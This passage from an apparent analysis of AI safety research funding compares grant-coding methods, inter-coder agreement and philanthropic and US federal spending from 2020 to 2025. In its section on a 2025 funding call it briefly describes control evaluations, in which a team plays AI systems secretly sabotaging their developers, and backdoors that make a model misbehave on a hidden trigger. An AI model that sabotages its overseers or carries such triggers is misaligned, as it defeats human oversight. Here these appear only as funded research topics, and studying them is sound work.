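| Strauss and colleagues | Own cluster | Own cluster | Privacy and security |
| Juric and colleagues | Assurance | No entry | Robustness |

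The eight clusters are the best starting point for sorting money because they keep the disputed topics apart. An analyst can merge narrow categories later under any rule without reading the awards again, which she would have to do to split a broad one. The scheme still needs to separate work on deception from work on helpfulness and to add formal verification, which none of the eight definitions mentions. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 12 problems don't include it either, and Juric and colleagues left verifiability out of their count because they couldn't find search terms that returned relevant papers. This is a serious gap for a comparison with governments, which pay for a lot of verification.

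### Three ways to code an award

Whatever the categories, an award that touches several of them needs a rule for its money. There are three in common use:

Main-purpose total for a category = sum of the awards whose chief aim is that category

Any-mention total for a category = sum of the awards that mention that category at all

Fractional total for a category = sum of (award × weight), where each award's weights add to one

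Suppose 60% of a $1 million grant funds research on robustness and 40% funds research on deception. Main-purpose coding records $1 million of assurance and no alignment. Any-mention coding records $1 million of each. Fractional coding records $600,000 of assurance and $400,000 of alignment.

Main-purpose coding is quick, and its totals add up to the money spent, but it ignores each grant's minority aims. If a government programme made 100 grants of this kind, main-purpose coding would record no alignment research, although 40% of the money went there. This could happen in large public programmes with a small alignment component, so the method can make the common view of who pays for what seem more accurate than it is.

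Any-mention coding has the opposite fault, since it counts the same dollar in several categories. The US National Institutes of Health reports its spending by disease and research area this way, and the categories add up to more than its budget. This is reasonable for showing everything an agency does about, say, diabetes, but not for calculating each category's share of spending.

Coding grants by any mention of a keyword also picks up projects that have little to do with the subject. Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI and kept those whose title or abstract contained any of 23 terms, including "safety" and "alignment" but also "control", "testing" and "risk". That removed roughly half. They then used a language model to screen the rest for safety and reliability research, which removed around two-thirds of them. A keyword search of a grant database would probably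 overcount in the same way, and each false match would add a whole grant's budget to the total.

Any-mention totals are still useful as an upper limit. If the award descriptions are complete, no category can have received more than the sum of all the awards that mention it.

Fractional coding is the only one of the three that keeps the total correct and still shows minority aims. Strauss and colleagues applied the same idea to authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. This cut their count by around two-fifths. The shares of a grant's budget are usually harder to determine than the number of authors on a paper.

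### Precedents from climate aid and health research

Governments that give climate aid have faced this problem for decades. Donors that report to the OECD score each aid project with the "Rio markers". A project gets 2 if the climate goal is its principal objective, meaning that the donor wouldn't have funded it otherwise. It gets 1 if the goal is significant but secondary, and 0 if the project doesn't target the goal.

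The scores were meant to describe objectives, not to measure spending. Donors need amounts for their climate pledges, though, so many multiply each budget by a fixed weight. A principal score usually counts at 100%, but the weight for a significant score varies. The European Union uses 40%, and some governments have used 50%. A €10 million irrigation project with a secondary climate goal can therefore add €4 million or €5 million to the climate total, depending on the donor.

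Fixed weights have other faults besides differences between donors. A road with slightly bigger drains and a farm programme that spends most of its money on drought can both score 1 and so get the same weight. Donors score their own projects and have an incentive to score them generously. A project can also score on both cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, so adding the two totals without correcting for this counts some money twice.

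British health research offers a closer parallel, because the spending being classified is also for research. *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data* (Carter, Sherbon and Viney, 2016) argues that funders who want to coordinate need a consistent way to compare their spending. Britain uses the Health Research Classification System, which gives each project between one and five health codes. According to *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme*, a project's funding is split equally among its codes, regardless of how important each one is to the project. If a project has four codes, 25% of its funding is counted under each.

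Equal weights are crude, but nobody can adjust them to suit a conclusion. For AI safety, the best approach is probably to use equal weights by default and different weights only where a budget, staffing plan or other record supports them. The estimate should list the weights beside the awards so that a reader who disagrees can change them.

### Six awards under three methods

The September 2025 grant to FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research and runs events for the field, shows how much these choices matter. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant entry lists $28,675,000 over three years to expand the technical research team, start an internship and fellowship programme, set up a governance team, and cover related costs. It doesn't break down the total by purpose.

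FAR.AI's own announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), doesn't divide the money either, but it describes plans to expand the research team from 15 people to more than 30 and to support over 20 fellows a year. If each fellow stays for three months and the governance team has five members, both of which are guesses, the grant pays each year for about 15 person-years of research, five of fellowships and five of governance. Research is then 60% of the total.

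FAR.AI says its research ranges from robustness and deception to formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Robustness counts as assurance and deception as alignment. Safety cases for advanced AI use an assurance technique, often for an alignment purpose, so they belong in the overlap category. If the research portion is split equally, each of the three categories gets 20% of the grant, and the other 40% goes to work other than research.

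(The $30 million in the announcement is not a further sum to add to the grant. If it includes the whole three-year award, that one grant makes up as much as 96% of it, despite the long list of supporters.)

The other five awards are smaller:

- Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records $2,160,000 over three years for work on making AI "more trustworthy and beneficial to society". FAR.AI had by then done research on robustness and interpretability, taken on alignment projects and organised events, so the money splits equally four ways.
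- SRI's ALES project, part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, received $2.02 million for assurance at design time and for monitoring during operation. Each gets half.
- Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists $680,000 for several projects under one mentor. It all counts as alignment.
- Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Half counts as alignment and half as training.
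- Open Philanthropy also recommended $50,000 to FAR.AI for interpretability research, all of it overlap.

| Award | Thousands of dollars | Alignment | Assurance | Overlap | Outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI expansion | 28,675 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| FAR.AI general support | 2,160 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SRI, ALES | 2,020 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| FAR.AI alignment projects | 680 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
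| Interns in Berkeley | 500 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| FAR.AI interpretability | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any-mention coding, every weight above zero counts as a mention. Main-purpose coding needs a decision about the two broad FAR.AI awards, the expansion grant and the general support. By danger they are alignment, because the money comes from programmes concerned with advanced AI and catastrophic risks. By technique they could well be assurance, since FAR.AI lists adversarial robustness first among its published work. If conflicts go to the overlap category, they end up there. The totals, in thousands of dollars, are:

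| Method | Alignment | Assurance | Overlap | Outside research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, by danger | 32,015 | 2,020 | 50 | 0 | 34,085 |
| Main purpose, by technique | 1,180 | 32,855 | 50 | 0 | 34,085 |
| Main purpose, conflicts to overlap | 1,180 | 2,020 | 30,885 | 0 | 34,085 |
| Any mention | 32,015 | 32,855 | 32,905 | 31,335 | 129,110 |
| Fractional | 7,205 | 7,285 | 7,335 | 12,260 | 34,085 |

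Alignment receives 94% or 3% of the money, depending on which main-purpose rule the coder applies to two awards. Any-mention coding counts $34 million as $129 million. Fractional coding assigns 21% of the money to alignment.

Philanthropy paid for all the awards except SRI's. When the awards are sorted by danger, practically all of the philanthropic money counts as alignment. Under fractional coding, alignment gets 36% of the philanthropic money that went to research. The six awards are not a representative sample (four went to one organisation, and one makes up 84% of the money), so neither figure is strong evidence about philanthropy in general. But they show that a single large, mixed grant can determine the result.

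The fractional figures depend on guesses about FAR.AI's staffing. If research took only a third of the expansion grant, the alignment total would fall from $7.2 million to $4.7 million, and if it took four-fifths, the total would rise to $9.1 million. This range is wide, but much narrower than the gap between the main-purpose results. A fixed weight like those used for climate aid would do worse. If alignment were scored as a "significant" objective of the expansion grant, its share would be $11.5 million at a 40% weight or $14.3 million at 50%, at least double the $5.7 million estimated from the staffing plans.

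The alignment total also depends on the download date. Before an update in September 2025, Open Philanthropy listed apparently the same set of alignment projects at $2.4 million. Using that figure would more than double the alignment total in the rows where it is $1.18 million.

Two other FAR.AI awards would have been hard to include. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* describes $1.8 million for events and outreach, which isn't research. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* lists $12 million that FAR.AI was to pass on to others for technical safety work, and sorting that money by topic would require the list of final grants.

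### Measuring agreement between coders

If two careful people sort the same awards and get different results, the categories aren't clear enough to support a precise total. The simplest check is the share of awards on which they agree, but some agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

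A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose that Ana and Ben each sort the same 50 awards:

| | Ben: alignment | Ben: assurance | Ben: overlap | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: alignment | 12 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Ana: assurance | 1 | 15 | 2 | 18 |
| Ana: overlap | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Ben's total | 18 | 20 | 12 | 50 |

Ana and Ben agree on 12 + 15 + 6 = 33 of the 50 awards, or 66%. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the products of their totals for each category, divided by 50 squared, which is (18 × 18 + 18 × 20 + 14 × 12) ÷ 2,500 = 0.34. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.48, which puts their agreement roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

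The table is more useful than the number because it shows where Ana and Ben disagree. Of their 17 disagreements, 14 involve the overlap category and only three are between alignment and assurance. They need a clearer rule for what counts as overlap, rather than better definitions of alignment and assurance, and should then test the new rule on awards they haven't seen.

Kappa is especially helpful when one category is rare, as alignment probably is in a general government database. If two coders screen 100 awards and each labels a different five as alignment, their totals match even though they agree on none of the alignment awards. Their raw agreement is still 90%, because both label the remaining 90 as something else. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

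Neither measure weights awards by dollar value. Two coders who disagreed only about the FAR.AI expansion would agree on five of the six awards above, but on 16% of the dollars. It makes sense for two people to code every large award and a sample of the small ones, and to report agreement by dollar value as well as by number of awards.

### Abstracts, language models and funders' vocabulary

Even careful coders can't recover information missing from a grant record. The entry for FAR.AI's alignment projects names a mentor but no topics, and general support grants are deliberately not tied to a topic. The OECD's manual on research statistics advises particular care with budget items that governments officially call "science and technology activities", because not all of them contain research. Awards with "AI safety" in the title need the same care, since they may pay for a conference or an office.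 For the largest awards, a coder should also check the proposal, the recipient's announcement or the resulting papers.

Language models can sort thousands of entries with little effort and apply the same written definitions to each one, but they make mistakes that aren't visible in the totals. Strauss and colleagues defined a cluster for post-deployment risks that included sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and persuasiveness. The model still put several papers on these topics under alignment and other headings, and they had to list those papers separately. The one-label rule is partly responsible, since a paper on reducing sycophancy through training fits both the alignment and post-deployment clusters. They don't describe checking the classification against human coders, so its error rate is unknown.

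Health research has gone further towards automatic coding. British funders coded their projects by hand until 2018, when the system changed to automated coding from public titles and abstracts. According to the programme assessment, results vary between the two approaches, so changing methods partway through a series can show a shift in spending that never happened. Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?* explains how a commercial database trained software on the hand-coded projects to reproduce the codes. The software assigns a code only when the match is strong, so a code usually marks a grant's main focus. The threshold matters as much as the definitions, because a looser one would bring the results closer to any-mention coding.

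People should first code a few hundred AI awards by hand, because there is no established set to train on or test against. The model's agreement with the people can then be measured with kappa, separately for public and philanthropic awards, since their descriptions differ. Running the same model twice tests only its consistency, because it may make the same mistake both times. The estimate should also record the exact model and instructions, so that later updates can code awards the same way.

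Even perfect coding of abstracts would measure how researchers describe their work, and they write those descriptions for funders. In describing FAR.AI, Open Philanthropy wrote of making AI "trustworthy and beneficial". FAR.AI's January 2026 announcement referred to systems that are safe, robust and aligned with human values. Its own page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, puts security first. A keyword search could therefore classify the same laboratory under assurance, alignment or security, depending on the text searched.

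Robustness research can honestly carry all of those labels, and an applicant will naturally choose the one in the funder's call. A researcher who studies deceptive models has a reason to write "trustworthy" in an application to a government programme, and one who studies ordinary reliability has a reason to write "alignment" when applying to a foundation worried about advanced AI. If many applicants do this, counting by label would understate public spending on alignment and overstate philanthropic spending on it, which would make the common view look better supported than it is.

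The size of this effect is unclear. Coders could help estimate it by sorting papers from researchers who hold both public and philanthropic awards, without seeing who funded each paper. If the papers look alike but the grant abstracts differ, the sorting of grants depends partly on the vocabulary of their abstracts.

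## Philanthropic spending, 2020 to 2025

Philanthropic funders committed roughly $770 million to AI safety between 2020 and 2025, about two-fifths of it in 2025. That total includes policy and training money from funders that don't separate it from research. Probably around $510 million of the total paid for research.

The yearly series below is in millions of dollars. R marks a figure that the funder published or that someone totalled from the funder's listed grants, D marks a figure calculated from R figures, and G marks a guess.

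| Funder | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), technical | 15 G | 30 G | 62 R | 43 R | 46 R | 157 R |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 3 G | 7 G | 12 D | 30 R | 13 R | 35 R |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1 G | 2 G | 2 G | 4 R | 4 R | 3 G |
| FTX Future Fund | – | – | 32 R | – | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | – | 5 G | 5 G | 5 G | 5 G | 5 G |
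| Longview Philanthropy | 1 G | 2 G | 3 G | 5 G | 18 G | 60 R |
| Macroscopic | – | 15 R | 5 G | 5 G | 10 G | 30 G |
| Schmidt Sciences, safety programme | – | – | – | – | – | 10 R |
| Schmidt Sciences, safety share of AI2050 | – | – | 5 G | 5 G | 5 G | 5 G |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | – | 5 G | 10 G | 10 G |
| Manifund and individual donors | 1 G | 21 D | 1 G | 3 G | 3 D | 7 D |
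| Total | 21 | 82 | 127 | 105 | 114 | 322 |

Reported figures account for 66% of the money and guesses for 28%. Only two guesses exceed $20 million, so no single guess could change the totals much. The totals count some money twice because these funders give to one another.

### Open Philanthropy's row

The last two cells use Coefficient Giving's own technical totals. The funder has published nothing comparable for earlier years, so the 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety funding* (2024), an outsider's analysis of its grant database that took a few hours. The analysis took the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed policy grants and sorted the rest by topic. Its totals, excluding evaluations, were $62.1 million for 2022 and $43.4 million for 2023. The series uses those totals unchanged, so it understates both years by the amount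 granted for evaluations.

The analyst worked mostly from grant names, which don't always make a grant's purpose clear. Open Philanthropy's list includes $59,400 for "InterACT Lab", a lab name with no research topic, and $100,000 for an "AI Red-teaming Bootcamp", which is training even though red teaming sounds like testing. Reading every grant would be more careful, and it is feasible. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety at an average of $1.67 million a grant, which implies only about 200 grants. The median was $257,000, so a few large grants account for most of the money.

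The estimates for 2020 and 2021 have to be built up from individual awards. In 2021 the funder gave $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, about $9 million to Redwood Research and about $5 million to university groups working on robustness. Smaller grants probably bring that $25 million to about $30 million. The $15 million estimate for 2020 comes mostly from doubling the year's largest technical grant, about $7.7 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two older estimates give a rough check on the series total of $21 million for 2020. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk that year, and the total falls within that range. But the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put effective altruist spending on AI safety at about $40 million in 2019, so the 2020 total may be too low.

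Giving fell after 2022, partly because there were too few staff to make grants. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy had one grantmaker working mainly on technical safety. Peter Favaloro, who joined that work, later wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited it, but also that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety funding fell between 2022 and 2024, but the size of the fall is uncertain. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety funding* estimated an 83% fall, excluding evaluations. Its 2024 figure of $10.8 million was a projection from an incomplete year. Open Philanthropy's own total for 2024 was $46 million, of which about $21 million went to work other than agent benchmarks. That implies a fall of about two-thirds.

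### The other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $53 million to AI safety from 2019 to 2023, including $30 million in 2023. The 2023 figure includes Lightspeed Grants, a smaller scheme that Jaan Tallinn also financed. That leaves $23 million for 2019 to 2022. The fund gave about $18 million to all causes in 2022, and in 2024 about two-thirds of its giving went to AI safety. At the same share, AI safety would have received $12 million in 2022, leaving $11 million for 2019 to 2021. The series assigns most of that to 2021 because the first rounds were small.

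The Long-Term Future Fund's spending can be estimated the same way. It had given about $10 million to AI safety by the end of 2023, including $4.3 million that year. The $3 million figure for 2025 is a guess, made without a payout report.

The $32 million figure for the FTX Future Fund is an upper estimate, partly because it uses a broad definition of safety. The fund gave the non-profit Ought $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant. A stricter count would probably exclude that grant but include the $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's work on alignment theory at Cornell.

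A spending series should count what a funder gives, not what it receives, as the Future of Life Institute's case shows. In 2021 the institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, but could not have sold it for anything close to that. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates the institute's 2024 giving at $5 million, based on the programmes it had announced. It also lists a $25 million cryptocurrency gift to the institute, which also comes to $5 million a year when spread over 2021 to 2025, so the series uses $5 million throughout.

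Longview's figures are hard to reconcile. It said it directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 amount. But the running total on its website was $89 million at the end of 2025, which leaves only $29 million for all earlier years. In 2023 Longview had already counted more than $55 million across all causes since its founding. Either the website total covers something narrower, perhaps only AI, or it was out of date. The series counts the $29 million as AI money and puts most of it in 2024. If the $60 million includes work on other risks, the series' 2025 figure is too high.

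The $15 million listed for Macroscopic in 2021 is the amount it promised, under an earlier name, to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The table's other figures for Macroscopic are guesses.

Schmidt Sciences appears twice, once for its safety programme and once for AI2050. The safety programme gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of $370,000 each. AI2050 began in 2022 with $125 million over five years for researchers working on a list of hard problems in AI, including safety. The series spreads this evenly at $25 million a year and counts a fifth of it as safety spending. Schmidt Sciences also supports the Alignment Project, but the series excludes that contribution because UK AISI's announcement doesn't list amounts by backer.

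The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang founded in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, has raised about $30 million in three years. It hasn't published how much it has paid out. The series uses an assumed rate of $10 million a year, with the last $5 million assigned to 2026.

The amounts in the bottom row are mostly small, but the 2021 figure includes two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI, one of $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and one of $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. A survey of foundations could easily miss these gifts.

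### McAleese's count for 2024

The best-known outside count is McAleese's, which he published in 2023 and updated in January 2025. He downloaded the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the smaller funds, kept the AI safety grants and removed Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund so as not to count them twice. He then added programmes that had no database, using their announced budgets. For 2024 he arrived at $111.2 million:

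| Line | Millions of dollars | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | Philanthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | Philanthropic |
| NSF, safe learning-enabled systems | 10.0 | Public, partly philanthropic |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | Industry |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 | Philanthropic |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 | Philanthropic |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | Industry |
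| Manifund | 1.5 | Philanthropic |
| Other | 1.0 | Philanthropic |
| Total | 111.2 | |

McAleese's philanthropic lines add up to $88.3 million, while the series above has $114 million for the same year. The series uses Coefficient Giving's narrower technical total, which lowers the figure by $17.6 million, but it also includes $43 million from Longview, Macroscopic, AI2050 and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which McAleese leaves out. These differences partly cancel out, so the gap between the totals understates how much their contents differ.

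The $111.2 million is not all philanthropic money, because it includes industry-funded grants from the AI Safety Fund. The grants in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* went largely to evaluations, such as cybersecurity tests of AI agents that use computers.

McAleese's count can't show who pays for which kind of research, because he chose funders by the risks that concern them. He defines AI safety as research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and says that he doesn't intend to measure spending on nearer concerns, such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. This is sensible for his purpose, which was to help people find funding for AI safety research, but it leaves out Ford, MacArthur and most government programmes on trustworthy AI.

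McAleese estimated that academic funding from outside effective altruism contributed about $1 million a year, but his model ranged from $220,000 to $64 million depending on which researchers it counted. The low figure covers researchers linked to effective altruism, and the high one includes everyone else. He chose a number near the bottom because he was fairly sure that Open Philanthropy and similar funders already paid for most of the academic safety groups he knew of. He also cites an opposing estimate that academia contributes about as much as effective altruism does, because universities do so much work on robustness and transparency that even a heavily discounted share is large. The estimates differ on how much to value that adjacent work, which grant data can't determine.

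The exclusion is older than McAleese's post. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which put the whole field at $6.6 million in 2016, left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety, on the grounds that the relevance of such work is harder to judge and its budgets are harder to find. The best-known counts of the field have therefore excluded much of the assurance research since at least 2017.

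### Philanthropic money for assurance

Some of the money in these counts still paid for assurance. Around 2021, Open Philanthropy made a series of grants for "adversarial robustness research" to university groups, including ones at MIT, Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Tübingen. Most were for a few hundred thousand dollars, and MIT's was above $1 million. The grants totalled roughly $5 million, about a sixth of the funder's estimated technical giving that year. This is standard assurance work, although Open Philanthropy funded it through its programme on advanced AI.

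Open Philanthropy's $5 million for NSF's programme and the FTX Future Fund's $30,000 for robustness prizes at a computer vision conference were also for assurance. The Schmidt Sciences safety programme supports foundational research on the safety of AI systems. Without a classification of its 27 projects, it is reasonable to count half of its $10 million as assurance.

Large general foundations are the other funders to check, since they use the words "trustworthy" and "responsible" far more than the safety funders do. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. That is more than the series shows for all philanthropic AI safety giving in 2023, so the estimate depends heavily on whether it is included.

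Very little of the foundations' $200 million appears to be for research. The foundations named five aims: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for the public good, helping workers adapt, making AI more transparent and accountable, and supporting international rules. Only the transparency and accountability aim would naturally include technical work, such as methods for auditing a model. If the five aims get equal money and half of that aim's share goes to research, research gets $20 million, or 10% of the total, and the rest goes to advocacy, policy and applications. This is a guess, and the foundations could replace it by publishing a breakdown.

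Hewlett was not among the ten. In 2017 it joined Omidyar Network and others in a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance, based partly at the MIT Media Lab. Its later spending in the area went mainly to cybersecurity policy, which is not assurance research either.

The $20 million should stay on its own line because some readers will want to include it and others won't. An audit for racial bias in a hiring tool is assurance in the sense that it checks whether a system performs as it should, but it has little in common with research on robustness against attackers.

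### Shares from the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals is the best guide to what its recent spending was for, because it lists 21 research topics and marks eight as preferred and three as facing a high bar. The detailed guide published alongside it (Open Philanthropy, 2025) also sets out what a proposal must do to qualify, so researchers can classify topics by the danger they address as well as by technique.

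Almost all the topics concern a system with the wrong goal. For jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, the funder wants cases where the model competently pursues a forbidden goal. The funder excludes hallucinations and mistakes because it expects them to disappear as models improve, and this rules out much of ordinary assurance research. It also ranks accidental misbehaviour above attacks by outsiders, writing in its guide that it is "more interested in safety" than security.

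The techniques are often ones used in assurance. In a control evaluation, one team plays AI systems that are secretly trying to sabotage their developers, and a second team tries to get useful work out of them or at least catch them. The guide notes a large overlap with security research on malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Work on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, tests whether safety training can find or remove a planted fault. Research on alternatives to adversarial training has to improve a single model's worst behaviour without a second model monitoring it.

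Robust unlearning, which means permanently removing dangerous knowledge from a model, is the exception and fits assurance most closely. The funder's first reason for wanting it is that someone might use a model to build a biological weapon, which is a misuse risk. The test for it is also a standard robustness test, in which attackers with full access to the model try to recover the removed knowledge.

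Under the rule that sends a topic to the overlap category when its danger and technique point in different directions, the 21 topics divide like this:

| Cluster in the call | Alignment | Assurance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Model transparency | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Trust from first principles | 1 | 0 | 1 |
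| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 14 |

Alignment accounts for 29% of the topics, assurance 5% and overlap 67%. Giving the funder's favourite topics double weight and the discouraged topics half weight changes the shares only slightly, to 25%, 4% and 71%. The choice of coding rule matters far more. Coding by danger alone puts 20 of the 21 topics in alignment, while coding by technique alone puts six in alignment, five in assurance and ten in overlap.

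These are shares of topics, not of money. The call's expected budget was only about a quarter of the funder's technical giving in 2025, and the list of topics was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". But the 2024 grants had a similar emphasis. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety funding* classified 68% of that year's listed technical grants as evaluations and benchmarks, all of which belong in the overlap category.

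Alignment probably received a larger share of the money in earlier years. MIRI worked on mathematical theory for aligning very capable systems, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI studied how machines can learn what people want. A reasonable assumption is that alignment received half of the research money from 2020 to 2022 and 27% afterwards.

Next, the estimate excludes spending that isn't research. It counts 85% of Open Philanthropy's technical grants because some include training. The other funders need a larger deduction. Tallinn's priorities for his fund include liability laws and certificates for data centres. McAleese lists four of the fund's 2023 grants as examples. Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team received 67% of that money, and a forecasting group and a campaign received the rest. Four chosen examples aren't a representative sample, and Longview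 and the Long-Term Future Fund also pay for policy or training, so half seems a fair central figure for the research share of these funders' grants.

These assumptions give about $510 million of research spending over six years, with a plausible range of $390 million to $630 million. About $170 million, or a third, went to alignment alone. About $30 million went to assurance alone, made up of the robustness grants, the gift to NSF, half of the Schmidt programme and one twenty-first (one topic of 21) of Open Philanthropy's other technical funding since 2022. The remaining $310 million or so went to research that counts as both.

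Classifying the research by danger alone would put more than 90% of it under alignment. Classifying it by technique alone would raise assurance to about $87 million, or 17%. Philanthropy spent more on alignment than on assurance under all three rules, but alignment accounts for most of its research only under the danger rule.

### Missing grants and the scale of 2026

Grant databases tend to understate spending in recent years. By October 2024, Open Philanthropy's database listed $28 million in technical grants for the year, which projects to about $34 million for all of 2024. The funder later reported 37% more than that projection, probably because some grants were entered late or never listed. This year's listings probably have a similar shortfall, though one year is thin evidence for its exact size.

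Money from new donors may widen the gap, since the database omits most of it. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of the total it directed that year.

Small grants can be hard to trace even when a fund lists them. Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) includes $44,552 to an anonymous recipient as a supplement to a three-month Open Philanthropy grant. Because the recipient is unnamed, outsiders can't match it to the original grant. The fund referred another grant to a private funder, so that money is not in the fund's own totals. These amounts are tiny compared with $157 million in annual spending, but they matter more in 2020 and 2021.

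Planned philanthropic funding for 2026 comes to about $1.5 billion, nearly three times the equivalent total for 2025. The 2026 total includes smaller funds but excludes the OpenAI Foundation's money, and it uses Coefficient Giving's wider definition, so it can't go in the series above. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, and it approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million, and Longview could reach $350 million if the second half of the year matches the first.

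Forecasts like these have been wrong before. A reader of McAleese's post used past giving to predict 2024 amounts. The prediction for the Future of Life Institute was $30 million, six times McAleese's later estimate, and the prediction for Open Philanthropy was $80 million instead of $63.6 million. But much of the 2026 money is already committed. Resolution's $160 million, if it arrives in full, would nearly equal the central estimate for all philanthropic alignment research from 2020 to 2025.

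## United States government spending, 2020 to 2025

US federal agencies put about $3.9 billion into AI research in fiscal year 2024, roughly 85 times what Coefficient Giving gave for technical safety in calendar 2024. The main federal budget documents don't give the share that went to safety. An analyst can estimate it by listing the programmes whose descriptions show they dealt with safety, or by sampling ordinary grants and applying the safety share in the sample to an agency's total.

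The named programmes total about $290 million for 2020 to 2025, of which about $175 million is for assurance and $115 million is in the overlap category. None of them belongs under alignment alone. Replacing NSF's named programmes with an estimate based on all its AI grants raises the total to about $660 million. Most of the DARPA figures in both totals are guesses.

### What the federal records contain

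| Record | Finest level of detail | Does it separate safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| NITRD budget supplement | One agency's spending in one research area | No |
| NSF award search | One grant, with its abstract | Only where a programme has its own name |
| DARPA budget justification books | One programme, with a description and three years of money | No, but the descriptions usually make the purpose clear |
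| NIST budget requests | One initiative | Yes, for the AI Safety Institute |

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program coordinates federal computing research and publishes each agency's spending every year. Its *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) divides the spending into 12 research areas, including AI. Agencies reported $2,237 million in the AI area for fiscal 2024 and another $1,674 million of AI work in other areas, such as robotics and data analysis. The National Institutes of Health accounted for 59% of the second amount, so much of it is medical.

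The focus area closest to safety is "security and resilience of AI systems". It includes making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, but also countering AI-driven cyberattacks and protecting data. NITRD gives no amount for it.

NITRD lists some assurance research outside its AI area. Assured autonomy, for example, falls under networked physical systems, the area for machines that sense and act on their surroundings. DARPA ran a programme called Assured Autonomy but reports no money under networked physical systems. It also reports no AI work inside areas other than AI. If it files an AI security programme under cyber security, where it had $185 million in 2024, the federal AI total does not include that money.

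The totals also change a lot between editions. An earlier NITRD table listed $3,013 million for AI research in fiscal 2024, including supplemental funds. The later edition lists $3,911 million for the same year, 30% more, with no explanation for the increase. The earlier figure came from that year's enacted budget and the later one is NITRD's "actual" figure, so it is best to take each year's number from the edition published two budgets later. That number still measures the authority Congress gave agencies to commit money, not what they paid out.

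Misclassifying just 1 per cent of the 2024 total would shift the estimate by $39 million, not far below Coefficient Giving's $46 million for technical safety.

NSF's award search has the most detail. Each entry gives the recipient, the dates, the abstract and the programme that made the grant, so it is easy to find every award from a programme with a distinctive name. Because NSF pays some grants in instalments, an entry can show both the amount awarded so far and the total NSF intends to award, and a download has to use the same figure throughout. NSF also splits some joint projects into a separate award for each university, often with nearly the same abstract, so the number of awards can overstate the number of projects.

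The Pentagon justifies its budget to Congress in books that describe individual programmes. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) divides a "program element" for information technology into three projects. Each project lists its programmes with a description, plans for the coming years and three annual amounts. One project covers AI and "human-machine symbiosis". DARPA spent $69 million on it in fiscal 2018 and requested $161 million for 2020. It wanted machines that could act as "trusted partners to human operators", a phrase that covers speech understanding and question answering as well as any safety work.

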